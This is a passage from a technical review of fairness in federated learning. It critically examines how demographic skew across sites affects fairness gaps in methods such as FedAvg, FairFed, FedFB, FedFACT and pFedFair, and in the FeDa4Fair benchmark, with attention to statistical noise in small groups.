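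The HIV study shows the same effect with real sites. Rahman and colleagues report that the true positive rate of a FedAvg model ranges from 7% in Sofia to 54% in Brighton, a difference of 47 points. This gap is between sites rather than demographic groups, but the same statistics apply. The test set has about 250 HIV-positive people, an average of 19 per city. If the underlying true positive rate were 30% in every city and each had 19 positive people, chance would produce a difference of about 35 points between the highest and lowest cities. Among the nine cities with at least ten positive people, the reported difference is 36 points.

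Intervals for such a summary usually come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test patients with replacement and recalculates the summary each time. Lum and colleagues show that this makes the problem worse, because resampling adds about as much sampling error as the original sample already contains. In their test with 100 groups, 5,000 people and no true differences, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained the true value in 1,000 attempts. Subtracting the average squared standard error once didn't help. Subtracting about twice as much, to allow for both rounds of sampling, brought coverage to over 99%, and coverage was 93% to 95% when the groups truly differed.

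They also trained a model on Adult and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The ordinary intervals indicated clear disparities, but the corrected ones included zero. American Indians and Eskimos make up 0.9% of that test set, and the oldest age group 0.1%.

The correction applies to the variance, not to the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. To judge that difference, a researcher can simulate a fair model thousands of times, giving every group the same rate and keeping the real group sizes, and record the difference each time. The reported gap is evidence of unfairness only to the extent that it exceeds these simulated differences. Dropping small groups also reduces the error, but Lum and colleagues warn that it may further marginalise people who are already underrepresented in the data.

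### Which patients to test on

A site's own test set measures that site's gap, but with the least precision. Combining the sites' test sets gives more patients from each group. In FairFedMed-Oph, this raises the number of ill Spanish speakers from about 9 to 26 and reduces the margin of error from ±26 points to ±15. But the combined set measures the pooled gap, where gaps in opposite directions at different sites can cancel out.

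In a simulated study, the researchers hold all the data, so they can also test every model on the same patients. Makhanov, Abdikenov and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification*, set aside 10% of their images before dividing the rest among eight artificial sites. They tested every model on the set-aside images, including one trained on the pooled data. This is a good design for studying skew, because any change in the gap must come from the model if the test patients stay the same while the split of the training data changes. Without patient identifiers, though, they could not rule out that images of the same patient appear in both training and test data, which would make accuracy look too high.

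Testing on an outside population shows whether the gap persists elsewhere. It may also be the only way to include enough patients from a rare group, for instance by testing at a hospital with many Spanish speakers. But the outside hospital may use different scanners or criteria for diagnosing glaucoma, so a larger gap there may not come from how the federation trained the model.

### Three sources of variation

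The gap measured in a simulated study would change somewhat if the researcher divided the records into sites again, retrained the model, or chose a new set of test patients. Retraining changes the gap because the model starts from random parameters and sees the records in random order.

Many papers repeat only the training, with different random seeds, and report the spread. This spread doesn't measure how much the result would vary with other patients, because every run uses the same ones. Li and colleagues, for example, report 83.3% with a variation of 0.0, but a standard approximation for AUC gives a standard error of about 10 points with eight ill and nine healthy patients.

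When the variations from the split, the training and the test sample are independent, their variances add up. Suppose they give a gap standard deviations of 6, 2 and 13 points respectively. The total standard deviation is √(36 + 4 + 169) = 14.5 points, but someone who repeats only the training will report a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging over 20 training runs lowers the total only to 14.3 points.

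Bootstrapping the test patients has the opposite limitation. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of fairness corrections in early warning systems, reports intervals from 5,000 resamples for every group, including one with only 42 people. The resampling keeps each method's learned parameters fixed, so the intervals cover uncertainty from the evaluation but not from retraining.

A single split can be misleading even with a large test set. Makhanov and colleagues found that one network distinguished benign from malignant tumours with 89.65% accuracy after federated training and 85.69% after training on all the data together. With about 1,585 test images, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it. But they ran each configuration once and say they cannot rule out a favourable random partition.

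Rahman and colleagues measured how much one random division can affect results. They trained two classifiers on the combined data, logistic regression and an ensemble method called EasyEnsemble, which had AUCs of 0.692 and 0.696 on the original division into training and test data. Over ten new divisions, the averages were 0.664 and 0.696, and EasyEnsemble had the higher AUC every time. The original division had, by chance, made logistic regression look better than it usually did. The ten divisions are not independent because they reuse the same people, and Rahman and colleagues did not test the result for significance. Redrawing the sites in FairFedMed-Oph would also reuse the same people, so it would show how much the split matters but would not add Spanish speakers.

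### What a report should contain

The table of counts that describes a split should cover the test sets too, with the number of people the model flagged in each cell. Readers can then calculate every threshold-based gap and its interval for themselves. A report also needs:

- Each group's rate with its own interval, because a gap alone does not show which group is small.
- The pooled gap calculated from summed counts, next to the site gaps, with the rule for undefined gaps and the number of sites affected.
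- For a gap across several groups, the value that a fair model would show by chance with the same group sizes.
- The number of splits, training runs per split and test sets, with the variation from each given separately.

Comparisons between methods should use the same splits and test patients for each method, and include the same patients in each resample. Rahman and colleagues do this. They also named four main comparisons before the final analysis and adjusted the p-values of the rest for the number of tests. They point out that with five paired training runs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common test for paired results, can never reach the 5% level because its smallest possible p-value is 0.0625.

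## What happens to models when demographic skew is varied

Distributing the same training records differently across sites can change the resulting model. With plain federated averaging (FedAvg), the pooled fairness gap usually changes little. It often changes much more with methods designed to make the model fairer, because many of them rely on each site's own data on the demographic groups.

### How skew reaches the model

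At a site where 4% of the records belong to women, those records get 4% of the weight in the average loss that local training reduces. The local model can do well on the site's data overall while predicting badly for women, so the site's update tends to serve them poorly. In the three-site example used earlier, this site's update also gets the largest weight, 0.42, when the updates are averaged.

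But another site in the example is 78% women, and the total weight of women in training is the same under any split. If site k has weight nₖ/n and a share pₖ of women, that total is the sum of (nₖ/n)·pₖ, which is the number of women divided by the number of records, or 33% in the example. If every site took one training step per round on all its records, the weighted average would be the same step that pooled training takes, and the split would make no difference.

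Skew affects FedAvg because sites take many training steps between averages. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, there are as many women as men, and the average loss is (θ − 1)² for women and 4θ² for men. Pooled training reaches θ = 0.2. If all the women are at one site and all the men at another, and each site trains until it stops improving, the sites reach θ = 1 and θ = 0, and the average is 0.5 in every round. If each site is half women and half men, both reach 0.2, and so does the average. In this example skew lowers the loss for women and raises it for men, but with some other loss curves it would do the reverse.

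Debiasing at each site separately is also a problem because each site adjusts the data to its own demographic mix. Reweighting, a standard debiasing technique, makes some records count more in training so that the outcome is equally common in every group. A woman with a positive label gets a weight equal to the overall rate of positive labels divided by the rate among women. In the three-site example, 11% of women and 30% of men have a positive label at every site, but the overall rates at the sites are 15%, 24% and 29%. A woman with a positive label therefore gets a weight of 1.4 at the first site and 2.7 at the third, compared with 2.2 if the weights were calculated from the pooled data.

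After local reweighting, women and men have equal rates at every site. In the pooled data, however, the weighted rate is 18% for women and 26% for men, because most women are at the site with the lowest rate. Local reweighting has removed 11 points of the original 19-point gap. With an i.i.d. split, it would have removed the whole gap.

Zeng and colleagues prove that when group proportions differ between sites, there are datasets on which FedAvg cannot bring the pooled demographic parity gap to zero with any choice of local fairness limits, although training on pooled data can. They also show that training a fair model separately at each site and averaging the predictions can fail even when the proportions are equal. In their example, two sites each have equal numbers from both groups but very different features, and the pooled gap cannot fall below about 21 points.

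### FairFed's reweighting rule

FairFed, the method of Ezzeldin and colleagues, leaves debiasing to the sites. It starts from the FedAvg weights and, as described earlier, shifts weight in each round towards sites whose gaps are close to the pooled gap. With Δₖ as the distance between a site's gap and the pooled gap, the update is

new weightₖ = old weightₖ − β·(Δₖ − average Δ)

The fairness budget β sets how much the site weights change, and β = 0 gives FedAvg. Suppose three sites have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the pooled gap is −18 points and the site gaps are −15, −24 and −30. The site gaps differ from the pooled gap by 3, 6 and 12 points, an average of 7. At β = 1, the default, the weights become 0.64, 0.31 and 0.05.

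The weight changes accumulate across rounds. If the distances stayed the same, the third site would have no weight after the second round and a negative weight after the third. The printed formula has no floor at zero, so an implementation needs one. The floor matters most under strong skew, where some sites start with very little weight. In the published split of Adult at α = 0.1, the smallest site starts at 0.012, so a distance just over 1.2 points above the average would make its weight negative in the first round. Small sites also have the noisiest gaps.

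FairFed gives more weight to sites whose gap is closer to the pooled gap, whether or not those sites are fair. A site with no gap loses weight if the pooled gap is large and the other sites are close to it. FairFed therefore depends on the sites' own debiasing to bring the pooled gap down. When Ezzeldin and colleagues let only some sites reweight their data, at least 40% of sites had to do so before FairFed beat local reweighting with ordinary averaging.

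### Adult and COMPAS from α = 0.1 to α = 5000

The experiment in FairFed, which Ezzeldin and colleagues released in 2021 and published in 2023, is still the usual reference for the effect of skew. They trained logistic regression on Adult and on the COMPAS rearrest dataset at five values of α, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The table gives the equal opportunity gap between women and men on Adult in percentage points, with negative values meaning women fare worse.

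| Method | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 10 | α = 5000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −17.4 | −17.3 | −17.6 | −17.9 | −18.0 |
| Local reweighting | −6.5 | −4.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Global reweighting | −3.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| FedFB | −1.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| FairFed with reweighting | −1.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| FairFed with fair representations | 2.3 | −0.9 | −7.1 | −17.4 | −18.7 |
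| FairFed with FairBatch | −2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

FedAvg's gap varies by less than a point between nearly identical sites and extremely skewed ones, and its accuracy stays between 83.5% and 83.7%. As expected from the arithmetic above, local reweighting works well from α = 0.5 upwards but leaves part of the gap at smaller values. Global reweighting, in which the server calculates one set of weights from all the sites' counts, works better at those values.

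The fair-representations row changes most. This method transforms the features at each site to remove information about the protected attribute before training. Combined with FairFed, it has a gap of 2.3 points at α = 0.1, but at α = 5000 its gap is slightly worse than FedAvg's. The α = 5000 result is probably the better guide to what the method does on Adult, since similar sites transform their features in nearly the same way. The small gap at α = 0.1 may be a by-product of combining models trained on differently transformed features, which also lowers accuracy by about a point. Researchers who tested only α = 0.1 would recommend this method, although they would reject it if they tested only α = 10.

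The ranking is different on COMPAS, where the attribute is race. FedAvg's gap is between −6.5 and −7.8 points, and global reweighting hardly improves on it at any α. FairFed with FairBatch, which adjusts each group's weight during training, reduces the gap to −4.8 points at α = 0.1 and −3.1 at α = 5000. FairFed with fair representations has a gap of 2 to 5 points in the opposite direction at every α, without the reversal it shows on Adult.

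Some percentages in the paper's text do not match its table. The text gives FairFed's improvement over FedAvg at α = 0.1 as 93% on Adult and 50% on COMPAS, but the best FairFed results in the table give 90% and 43%. For global reweighting on Adult, the improvement is 73% in the text but 83% when calculated from the table.

The table probably makes the debiasing methods look fairer than they are. For each method, Ezzeldin and colleagues chose the settings with the average gap closest to zero. They tried three learning rates for most methods. For those based on FairBatch, including FedFB, they also tried four further settings with each learning rate, which gave those methods more chances of landing near zero. The table also appears to average signed gaps, so a method that favoured women by 10 points in half the runs and men by 10 points in the other half would score zero. This averaging is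 most likely to hide large gaps at α = 0.1, where the splits differ most from one seed to the next.

Differences of a point or two between methods also mean little. If a fifth of Adult serves as the test set, it contains about 330 high-earning women, and the standard error of the gap is about 3 points. FedAvg's 17-point gap and the difference between local reweighting at α = 0.1 and α = 5000 are large enough to take seriously, but the ranking of the four best methods in any column is unreliable.

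Skew did make FedAvg's accuracy vary more across sites. The standard deviation rose from 1.0 point at α = 5000 to 8.2 points at α = 0.1. This can happen even if the model is equally accurate for each group at every site. If it were right for 92% of women and 80% of men everywhere, it would be right for 91% of people at a site that is 95% women and 81% at one that is 5% women. A hospital that judged the shared model by accuracy on its own patients could still conclude that the model served it poorly.

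At the single-sex sites described earlier, local reweighting did no better than FedAvg. FairFed reduced the gap by 27% and global reweighting by 15%, both far less than at α = 0.1.

### US states and hospital nurses

The same paper includes two natural partitions. The first divides census income data into 51 sites, the 50 US states and Puerto Rico, and its attribute is race, recorded as white or non-white. Sites have between 3,064 records (Wyoming) and 195,665 (California), and the white share ranges from 26% in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont. The second divides 1,560 records from workers at a Los Angeles hospital into three sites: day-shift nurses, night-shift nurses and nursing assistants. Here the model uses wearable sensor data to predict whether a person's stress is above their own average, and the attribute is gender.

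| | States: accuracy | States: equal opportunity gap | Nurses: accuracy | Nurses: equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 80.0% | −6.2 | 56.7% | −19.9 |
| Local reweighting | 80.0% | −6.6 | 56.7% | −6.4 |
| FairFed with reweighting | 79.9% | −5.0 | 55.6% | 0.4 |

For the states, local reweighting was slightly worse than doing nothing, and FairFed removed about a fifth of the gap, compared with 90% on Adult at α = 0.1. The states differ in wages, industries and much else besides their racial mix, so one state's reweighting may suit another badly even where the proportions match. The baseline gap was also smaller, which left less to remove. With over 1.6 million records, sampling error is small enough for FairFed's 1.2-point improvement to be real, but the gain is modest given the added complexity.

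Local reweighting did much better on the nurses, whose sites are fairly similar in gender (82%, 77% and 61% women). Their index of dissimilarity is 0.14, below that of Adult at α = 10. However, always guessing "not stressed" would be right about 53% of the time, so none of these models predicts stress well. If a fifth of the records were used for testing, the true positive rate for men would be based on about 33 records, with a standard error of about 9 points. The drop from 19.9 to 6.4 is plausible, but the difference between 6.4 and 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

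### Bias that spreads from a few sites

In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, Chang and Shokri (2023) found that, on naturally partitioned data, the bias of a few sites against under-represented groups spread through the shared model to all the others. The shared model was also more biased than one trained on the sites' pooled data, so they blame the training algorithm. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they measured demographic parity and equalized odds, and asked whether biased sites worsen the fairness that other sites experience on their own data. Their results contrast with FedAvg's flat row in the table, which would suggest that federated training is harmless to fairness, or at least no worse than pooled training.

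They trace the effect to a small number of model parameters, in which biased sites unintentionally encode their bias. The shared model depends more on the sensitive attribute as training goes on. One site's influence can accumulate over rounds despite averaging. If a site with a tenth of the weight raises one parameter by 0.5 in every round and the other sites leave it unchanged, the shared value rises by 0.05 a round and by 1.0 after 20 rounds. The other sites will leave the parameter unchanged if it hardly affects their own losses, which is likely if it mainly concerns a group with few members at those sites.

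Alharbi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Questionable Fairness in Federated Learning*, tested several models and datasets and proposed new ways of partitioning data to resemble real sites. They concluded that federated learning is highly vulnerable to unfairness because its data are non-i.i.d.

By contrast, in *FairFML*, a study of gender gaps among cardiac arrest patients, Li and colleagues found that FedAvg and a personalised version of it were fairer than the centralised model on some measures and at some sites. Adding a penalty for differences between the scores of women and men with the same outcome improved the fairness measures by up to 65% compared with the centralised model, and AUC fell by less than 0.02.

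That 65% reflects the penalty more than federated training, because the centralised model had no penalty. The experiment also cannot show how gender skew affects fairness, because it split the data by race and age and did not control the proportion of women at each site. With six sites, each test set has about 370 patients, of whom roughly 37 had a good outcome, so the sites' equalized odds gaps are also noisy.

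These findings conflict less than they seem to because the studies varied different things, though both kinds of split are called "non-i.i.d." Ezzeldin and colleagues moved women and men between sites at random, which leaves the relation between features and income the same at every site, and they measured the pooled gap. In a natural partition, a site can have a relation between group and outcome that exists nowhere else, and FedAvg carries some of it into the global model. The type of model may also contribute. Logistic regression has a single best solution and few parameters, so its local models can drift apart less than those of a neural network. However, the neural network that Hamman and Dutta trained on Adult was also insensitive to gender proportions, so the kind of split is the more likely explanation.

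### Letting the server set the group weights

Zeng and colleagues designed FedFB to avoid local correction. Each site reports sums of its losses for each group and outcome through secure aggregation. The server uses the totals to set a weight for each group's errors, and every site trains with the same weights in the next round. This imitates FairBatch on pooled data, so in principle how the data is divided among sites should matter little.

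They tested FedFB on 5,000 synthetic records at the three levels of skew described earlier, with five runs each:

| Skew | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 66.9% (± 4.0) | 5.8 (± 4.2) |
| Medium | 72.5% (± 1.2) | 5.1 (± 1.8) |
| High | 70.3% (± 1.2) | 1.3 (± 0.8) |
| Pooled training with FairBatch | 72.6% (± 0.9) | 2.8 (± 1.6) |

The gap is smallest when the sites are most skewed, and nothing in the method explains why. Chance probably plays a large part, because the low-skew runs varied a lot and Zeng and colleagues picked the step size that gave the fairest result. The results support their claim that FedFB does not break down under skew, but do not show how much skew harms other methods, because the comparison includes only FedFB and pooled training.

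The comparison at medium skew included more methods. FedAvg had a gap of 40.6 points, and applying FairBatch separately at each site reduced it to 30.5, with a standard deviation of 13.1 across runs. On similar synthetic data, local FairBatch had a larger gap than FedAvg, at 42.9 points against 36.0 with two sites and 49.1 against 38.2 with four. FedFB's gap was about 5 points or less in all three cases.

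Zeng and colleagues and Ezzeldin and colleagues both ran FedFB on Dirichlet splits of COMPAS. At α = 0.1, Zeng and colleagues report a demographic parity gap of 0.6 points, while Ezzeldin and colleagues report 13.3, almost the same as FedAvg. The main reason is probably that Zeng and colleagues set FedFB to reduce the demographic parity gap, whereas Ezzeldin and colleagues set it to reduce the equal opportunity gap, to match FairFed.

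FairFed's results also changed between versions of the paper. Zeng and colleagues took their FairFed figures from an early version, which gave a demographic parity gap of 2.1 points and an accuracy of 77.5% on Adult at α = 0.1. In the later version, FairFed with reweighting has a gap of 11.6 points and an accuracy of 83.0%, a very different balance between fairness and accuracy. In the early figures, the gap grew from 2.1 to 6.5 points as the sites became more alike, while accuracy rose to 82.4%. The gaps alone would suggest that demographic skew makes a model fairer.

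### When the split also changes outcomes

*FedFACT* (Zhang et al., 2025) compares a Dirichlet split on the sensitive attribute (concentration parameter 0.5) with a split that links the attribute to the outcome differently at each site. In the second split, each site k has a number γₖ drawn between 0.2 and 0.8. Group 0 records with a negative label and group 1 records with a positive label go to the sites in proportion to γₖ, and all other records go in proportion to 1 − γₖ.

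In an invented dataset of 3,300 women (group 0) and 6,700 men, with two sites drawing 0.8 and 0.2, 3% of the women and 63% of the men at the first site receive a positive label. At the second site, 33% of the women and 10% of the men do. Even a perfect model would have a demographic parity gap of 60 points in favor of men at the first site and 23 points in favor of women at the second.

The table shows the demographic parity gap in the pool and at the worst site, for FedAvg and for the version of FedFACT that adjusts a trained model's predictions under both pooled and site limits. COMPAS has two sites, and the other datasets have five. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and ENEM contains Brazilian university entrance exam results. Each figure is an average of five runs.

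| Dataset | Split | FedAvg: pooled / worst site | FedFACT: pooled / worst site | Accuracy lost by FedFACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Dirichlet | 27.7 / 35.9 | 1.4 / 6.4 | 2.4 |
| COMPAS | Outcome-linked | 25.1 / 40.4 | 4.1 / 6.8 | 4.7 |
| Adult | Dirichlet | 17.7 / 23.1 | 1.3 / 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Adult | Outcome-linked | 16.0 / 23.6 | 0.5 / 2.9 | 4.0 |
| CelebA | Dirichlet | 14.4 / 13.1 | 0.9 / 1.7 | 2.1 |
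| CelebA | Outcome-linked | 13.6 / 17.4 | 0.9 / 2.5 | 2.1 |
| ENEM | Dirichlet | 21.6 / 21.9 | 0.6 / 2.0 | 1.3 |
| ENEM | Outcome-linked | 18.2 / 30.7 | 0.7 / 2.1 | 1.5 |

On all four datasets, the outcome-linked split lowered FedAvg's pooled gap slightly and raised the gap at the worst site, by half a point on Adult and almost nine points on ENEM. FedFACT kept both gaps small under either split, but on COMPAS and Adult it lost about twice as much accuracy under the outcome-linked split as under the other.

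The most informative comparison is between two versions of FedFACT that intervene during training on Adult, one that limits only the pooled gap and one that also limits the site gaps. Under the Dirichlet split, adding the site limits changed the worst site gap from 4.1 points to 4.0. Under the outcome-linked split, adding them reduced it from 9.6 points to 2.4 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. This is the pattern expected from the earlier argument about random splits.

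Older methods responded less predictably to the change of split. On COMPAS, FairFed's pooled gap rose from 10.1 points under the Dirichlet split to 18.3 under the outcome-linked one, and its worst site gap rose from 10.2 to 24.5. On Adult, the same change raised its pooled gap by less than a point and lowered its worst site gap. Zhang and colleagues tuned the older methods themselves, with strict fairness settings. Their FairFed reaches only 59.4% accuracy on COMPAS under the Dirichlet split, against about 67% for FairFed with reweighting in the original paper by Ezzeldin and colleagues, so the gaps in the two papers are not comparable.

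### One site that differs from the rest

Lei and colleagues study a site whose majority group is the minority at the other sites. In their main test of pFedFair, they use five sites built from the Adult dataset. One has 2,000 men and 400 women, and each of the other four has 400 men and 2,000 women. They compare FedAvg, fairness training at each site alone, that training combined with FedAvg, and pFedFair, in which each site adapts the shared model.

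The paper's formula adds the gap in positive predictions to the gap in negative predictions. The two gaps are equal when the outcome is yes-or-no, so the figures below are half those printed in the paper, to match the demographic parity gap used elsewhere. "Other sites" is the average of the other four.

| Method | Differing site: accuracy | Differing site: gap | Other sites: accuracy | Other sites: gap |
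|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 85.1% | 9.4 | 87.2% | 13.3 |
| Fairness training alone | 81.9% | 1.9 | 85.4% | 1.5 |
| Fairness training with FedAvg | 81.9% | 5.2 | 86.3% | 3.2 |
| pFedFair | 84.7% | 1.6 | 86.7% | 1.1 |

Making the shared model fair lowered accuracy by 3.2 points at the differing site and by about one point at the others. The differing site's accuracy is 81.9% whether it trains alone or joins the federation, although Lei and colleagues say its performance drops significantly when it joins. Joining does make the model less fair at that site. pFedFair recovers most of the lost accuracy and all of the lost fairness, as their proof would suggest.

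The gaps at individual sites need careful interpretation because they may be based on few test records. If the 3,000 Adult test records are divided like the training records, the differing site has about 100 women to test on, and the standard error of its gap is about 3.6 points. The 2-point difference between that site and the others under fairness training with FedAvg is well within that error. On COMPAS, each site would have about 17 test records from its smaller group, and a perfectly fair model would show an average gap of about 10 points by chance. Lei and colleagues report only gaps below 4 points there for pFedFair, so either the test sets were larger than the description implies or the calculation smooths out much of the noise.

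Lei and colleagues also spread Adult over 20 and 50 sites, first with fixed proportions of 20% and 80% and then with proportions that varied around these values. Varying the proportions raised pFedFair's average gap by less than half a point. The number of sites mattered more, especially to sites training alone. Their average accuracy fell from about 85% with five sites to 77% with 20 and 75% with 50, because each had fewer records. pFedFair's accuracy was still 84.4% with 50 sites. A site with unusual patients therefore has more reason to join a federation when its own dataset is small, even if the shared model suits it less well than it suits other sites. Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) compare three ways of reducing unfairness when sites have conflicting requirements, and examine when a site benefits from taking part.

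## Benchmarks that give each site a different bias

A split that varies only the group proportions cannot give sites conflicting biases, because every site has about the same expected gap between groups as the pooled data.

Real institutions may each have a different bias. Heilmann and colleagues give the example of one hospital whose data are biased against an ethnic group because of local demographics and another whose data are biased against one gender because of how staff collected them. They built FeDa4Fair, a software library with ready-made datasets, to study such conflicts. *A Benchmark for Client-level Fairness in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2025) outlined a preliminary framework. The first full release of FeDa4Fair had four datasets from US census data, and the 2026 version has twelve.

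### Attribute bias and value bias

The benchmark has two main scenarios. Under attribute bias, sites differ in which attribute has the largest gap. For example, half the sites might have their largest gap between women and men, and the other half between racial groups. Under value bias, all sites have their largest gap on the same attribute but for different groups, such as African-American people at some sites and Asian people at others.

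Value bias is hard to see in pooled figures. Suppose a model approves 30% of Black applicants at one bank, 30% of Asian applicants at another, and 50% of all other loan applicants. If the banks have the same size and racial mix, the pooled approval rates are 40% for Black and Asian applicants and 50% for everyone else. The pooled gap is then 10 points, while the gap at each bank is 20. Heilmann and colleagues add that most fairness methods act on the group with the largest gap in the whole federation, so they may leave bias against the other group uncorrected.

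### Dropping and relabelling records

To create or enlarge a gap, the researcher chooses a site, a demographic group and two probabilities. The library deletes each of the group's negative records with the first probability, and changes a negative label to a positive one with the second. Researchers can set the probabilities for each site or draw them from a normal distribution for a set of sites. They can also limit the change to a combination of attributes, such as African-American women. Both operations come from research on attacks that corrupt training data, but here deletion simulates under-representation and relabelling simulates historical labelling errors.

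Suppose the positive label means earning over $50,000, and at one site four of the ten women and half of the men have that label.

| | Women, positive | Women, negative | Women's positive rate | Compared with men (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 4 | 6 | 40% | 10 points lower |
| Three negative records dropped | 4 | 3 | 57% | 7 points higher |
| Three negative records relabelled | 7 | 3 | 70% | 20 points higher |

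Both operations raise the women's positive rate, because one removes negative records and the other relabels them as positive. If the group's original rate is p, dropping a share d of its negative records changes the rate to p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)), and relabelling a share f changes it to p + (1 − p)·f. When the positive label is desirable, the alteration favours the group it targets, and if that group started with the lower rate, a small alteration narrows the gap. It disadvantages the group only when the positive label is undesirable, as with rearrest in COMPAS.

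Heilmann and colleagues describe sites as biased "against" or "toward" a group, but their gap formula covers both labels, so its value doesn't show the direction of the bias. A group 20 points ahead of everyone else gets the same value as a group 20 points behind.

### The census benchmark

The main datasets come from the 2018 American Community Survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. The 51 sites are the 50 states and Puerto Rico, the same natural partition that Ezzeldin and colleagues used to test FairFed. The attribute-bias version compares women with men, and white people with everyone else.

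Heilmann and colleagues trained two models on each state's own data, a logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They wanted the same attribute to have the larger demographic parity gap in both models, and that gap to exceed 9 percentage points in each. If a state didn't meet these conditions, they raised the drop rate in steps for the attribute with the larger gap. They did not relabel any census records.

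| Attribute with the larger gap | Sites | Altered | Left as collected | Drop rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Race | 29 | 11 | 18 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

One of the paper's summary tables gives a count of 21 sites for sex but lists 22. Only South Dakota and Utah met the criteria for sex bias without alteration, so the sex-biased sites depend on it much more than the race-biased ones do.

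The conflict between sites also depends on the fairness measure. The paper lists 17 states as more biased on race by the equalized odds gap, and none as more biased on sex. North Dakota, Oklahoma and Wyoming are race-biased by this measure but sex-biased by the other. An experiment that uses this dataset to evaluate a method for equalized odds would therefore not test attribute bias.

The value-bias version uses five racial categories and drops records in 12 states. The largest gap is for African-American people in 9 states, Asian people in 2, Alaska Natives or American Indians in 16, and people categorized as "Others" in 24.

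### Which way the census gaps moved

It is unclear from the published tables whether dropping records widened the gaps as the benchmark intends. Under the survey's coding, the records dropped to create a sex gap are women's. In the United States, women are less likely than men to earn over $50,000, so dropping low-earning women should at first narrow the gap. Suppose 25% of women and 40% of men in a state are high earners. A drop rate of 0.6, the rate used for Missouri and Puerto Rico, would raise the women's rate to 45% and cut the gap from 15 points to 5. Raising the drop rate further would bring the gap above 9 points only once women were well ahead of men.

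In Louisiana and Wyoming, where the drop rate was 0.1, women's positive rate cannot have exceeded men's. Heilmann and colleagues divided each state into five parts and found gaps of 20 to 27 points between the sexes in the recorded labels, while a drop rate of 0.1 changes a group's positive rate by at most about 2.6 points. If the dropped records were those of low earners, the labels in both states became slightly more equal.

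The software may have dropped women with high incomes. The formula refers only to "the negative label", and dropping high earners would widen the gap as intended. Or the gaps in the models' predictions, which determined the drop rates, may not have followed the gaps in the labels. The value-bias tables suggest that the first explanation is wrong. In 4 of the 12 altered states (Arkansas, Minnesota, Oregon and Puerto Rico), the group whose records were dropped does not have the largest gap afterwards, which could happen if dropping records narrowed its gap. Anyone who needs sites that disadvantage women should first calculate the positive rates of women and men at each site.

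### Dutch census records and celebrity photographs

FeDa4Fair also includes datasets built from the Dutch census and from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Neither source is divided into sites, so Heilmann and colleagues split each into 50 sites, or into 150 to imitate a federation of phones. In the Dutch attribute-bias data, some sites have a larger gap by sex and others by marital status. The value-bias data concern people who are never married, married, divorced or widowed.

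The Dutch alterations are much heavier than most of the census ones, with average probabilities of 0.5 for dropping and 0.4 for relabelling. Together they would raise the positive rate in a group of ten with four positive labels from 40% to about 75%.

For CelebA, the conflict is between sex and hair colour, or between black and blond hair. Hair colour is not usually a protected attribute, but the example shows that the library can handle images. Heilmann and colleagues did not train local models on CelebA because of the computation required, and report only the gaps in the data.

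### Federated models against local ones

Heilmann and colleagues compared each site's local model with three federated ones. The first used plain FedAvg. The second used PUFFLE, which adds a penalty during local training. For each batch of records, a site calculates one change to the model that would lower its error and another that would lower its demographic parity gap, then combines them. A setting called λ controls the balance between the two. Near 0, the gap has little influence, and near 1, the model becomes fair but not much better than guessing. The third used reweighing, the local method described earlier. Heilmann and colleagues applied both fairness methods to sex and gave PUFFLE a target gap of 0.05, with no guarantee that each site would meet it.

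On the attribute-bias census data, most sites had larger sex and race gaps with FedAvg than with their local models, and most of the FedAvg race gaps were above 25 points. PUFFLE and reweighing lowered the sex gap at every site, but their race gaps were larger than those of the local models at most sites, with exceptions such as Alaska and Vermont. Heilmann and colleagues report site-level results only as plots, so the exact changes are not available.

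They conclude that correcting for one attribute can increase unfairness on another. The census results support a narrower claim, that training a shared model increased the race gaps. The gaps under PUFFLE and reweighing were higher than those of local models but lower than those of FedAvg, so the corrections for sex did not make the shared model worse on race. It is odd that correcting for sex reduced the race gaps so much. The FedAvg run may have been unusual, since its settings were chosen for accuracy alone and training lasted only ten rounds.

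The Dutch results better support the broader conclusion. With 50 sites, PUFFLE lowered the gaps by both sex and marital status. With 150 sites, it lowered the marital-status gap at sites biased on marital status, but raised that gap above the local models' level at sites biased on sex. Reweighing changed little at most sites.

### Small groups in the value-bias data

On the value-bias census data, federated training made "Others" the group with the largest gap at more sites. This shift was stronger with PUFFLE and strongest with reweighing. In the Dutch data with 50 sites, the largest gap moved towards divorced people, whom Heilmann and colleagues describe as the least represented group. They conclude that small groups lose most from federated training, even though the overall race gaps improved slightly.

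A shared model may well serve small groups worse, because they contribute little to the average loss. But the benchmark's measure also makes this result more likely, because the largest of several gaps tends to belong to a group whose rate is poorly measured. Even with local models, Alaska Natives or American Indians and "Others" had the largest gap in 40 of the 51 states.

Wyoming shows how noisy these gaps can be. Its roughly 3,000 records are split into five parts of about 600 each. The sex gap in the labels ranges only from 21 to 27 points across the parts, but the race gap ranges from 40 to 100. In the two parts with a gap of 100 points, everyone in one racial group had a high income and nobody in another did, which is plausible only if at least one of the groups had very few people. The comparison with a simulated fair model described earlier would show how much of the shift towards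 small groups exceeds chance.

The experiment also provides little evidence about methods that target race, since both methods targeted sex. A method that corrected for race might help only the group with the largest pooled gap, a mistake Heilmann and colleagues warn about, but they did not test such a method on these data.

### When joining helps a site

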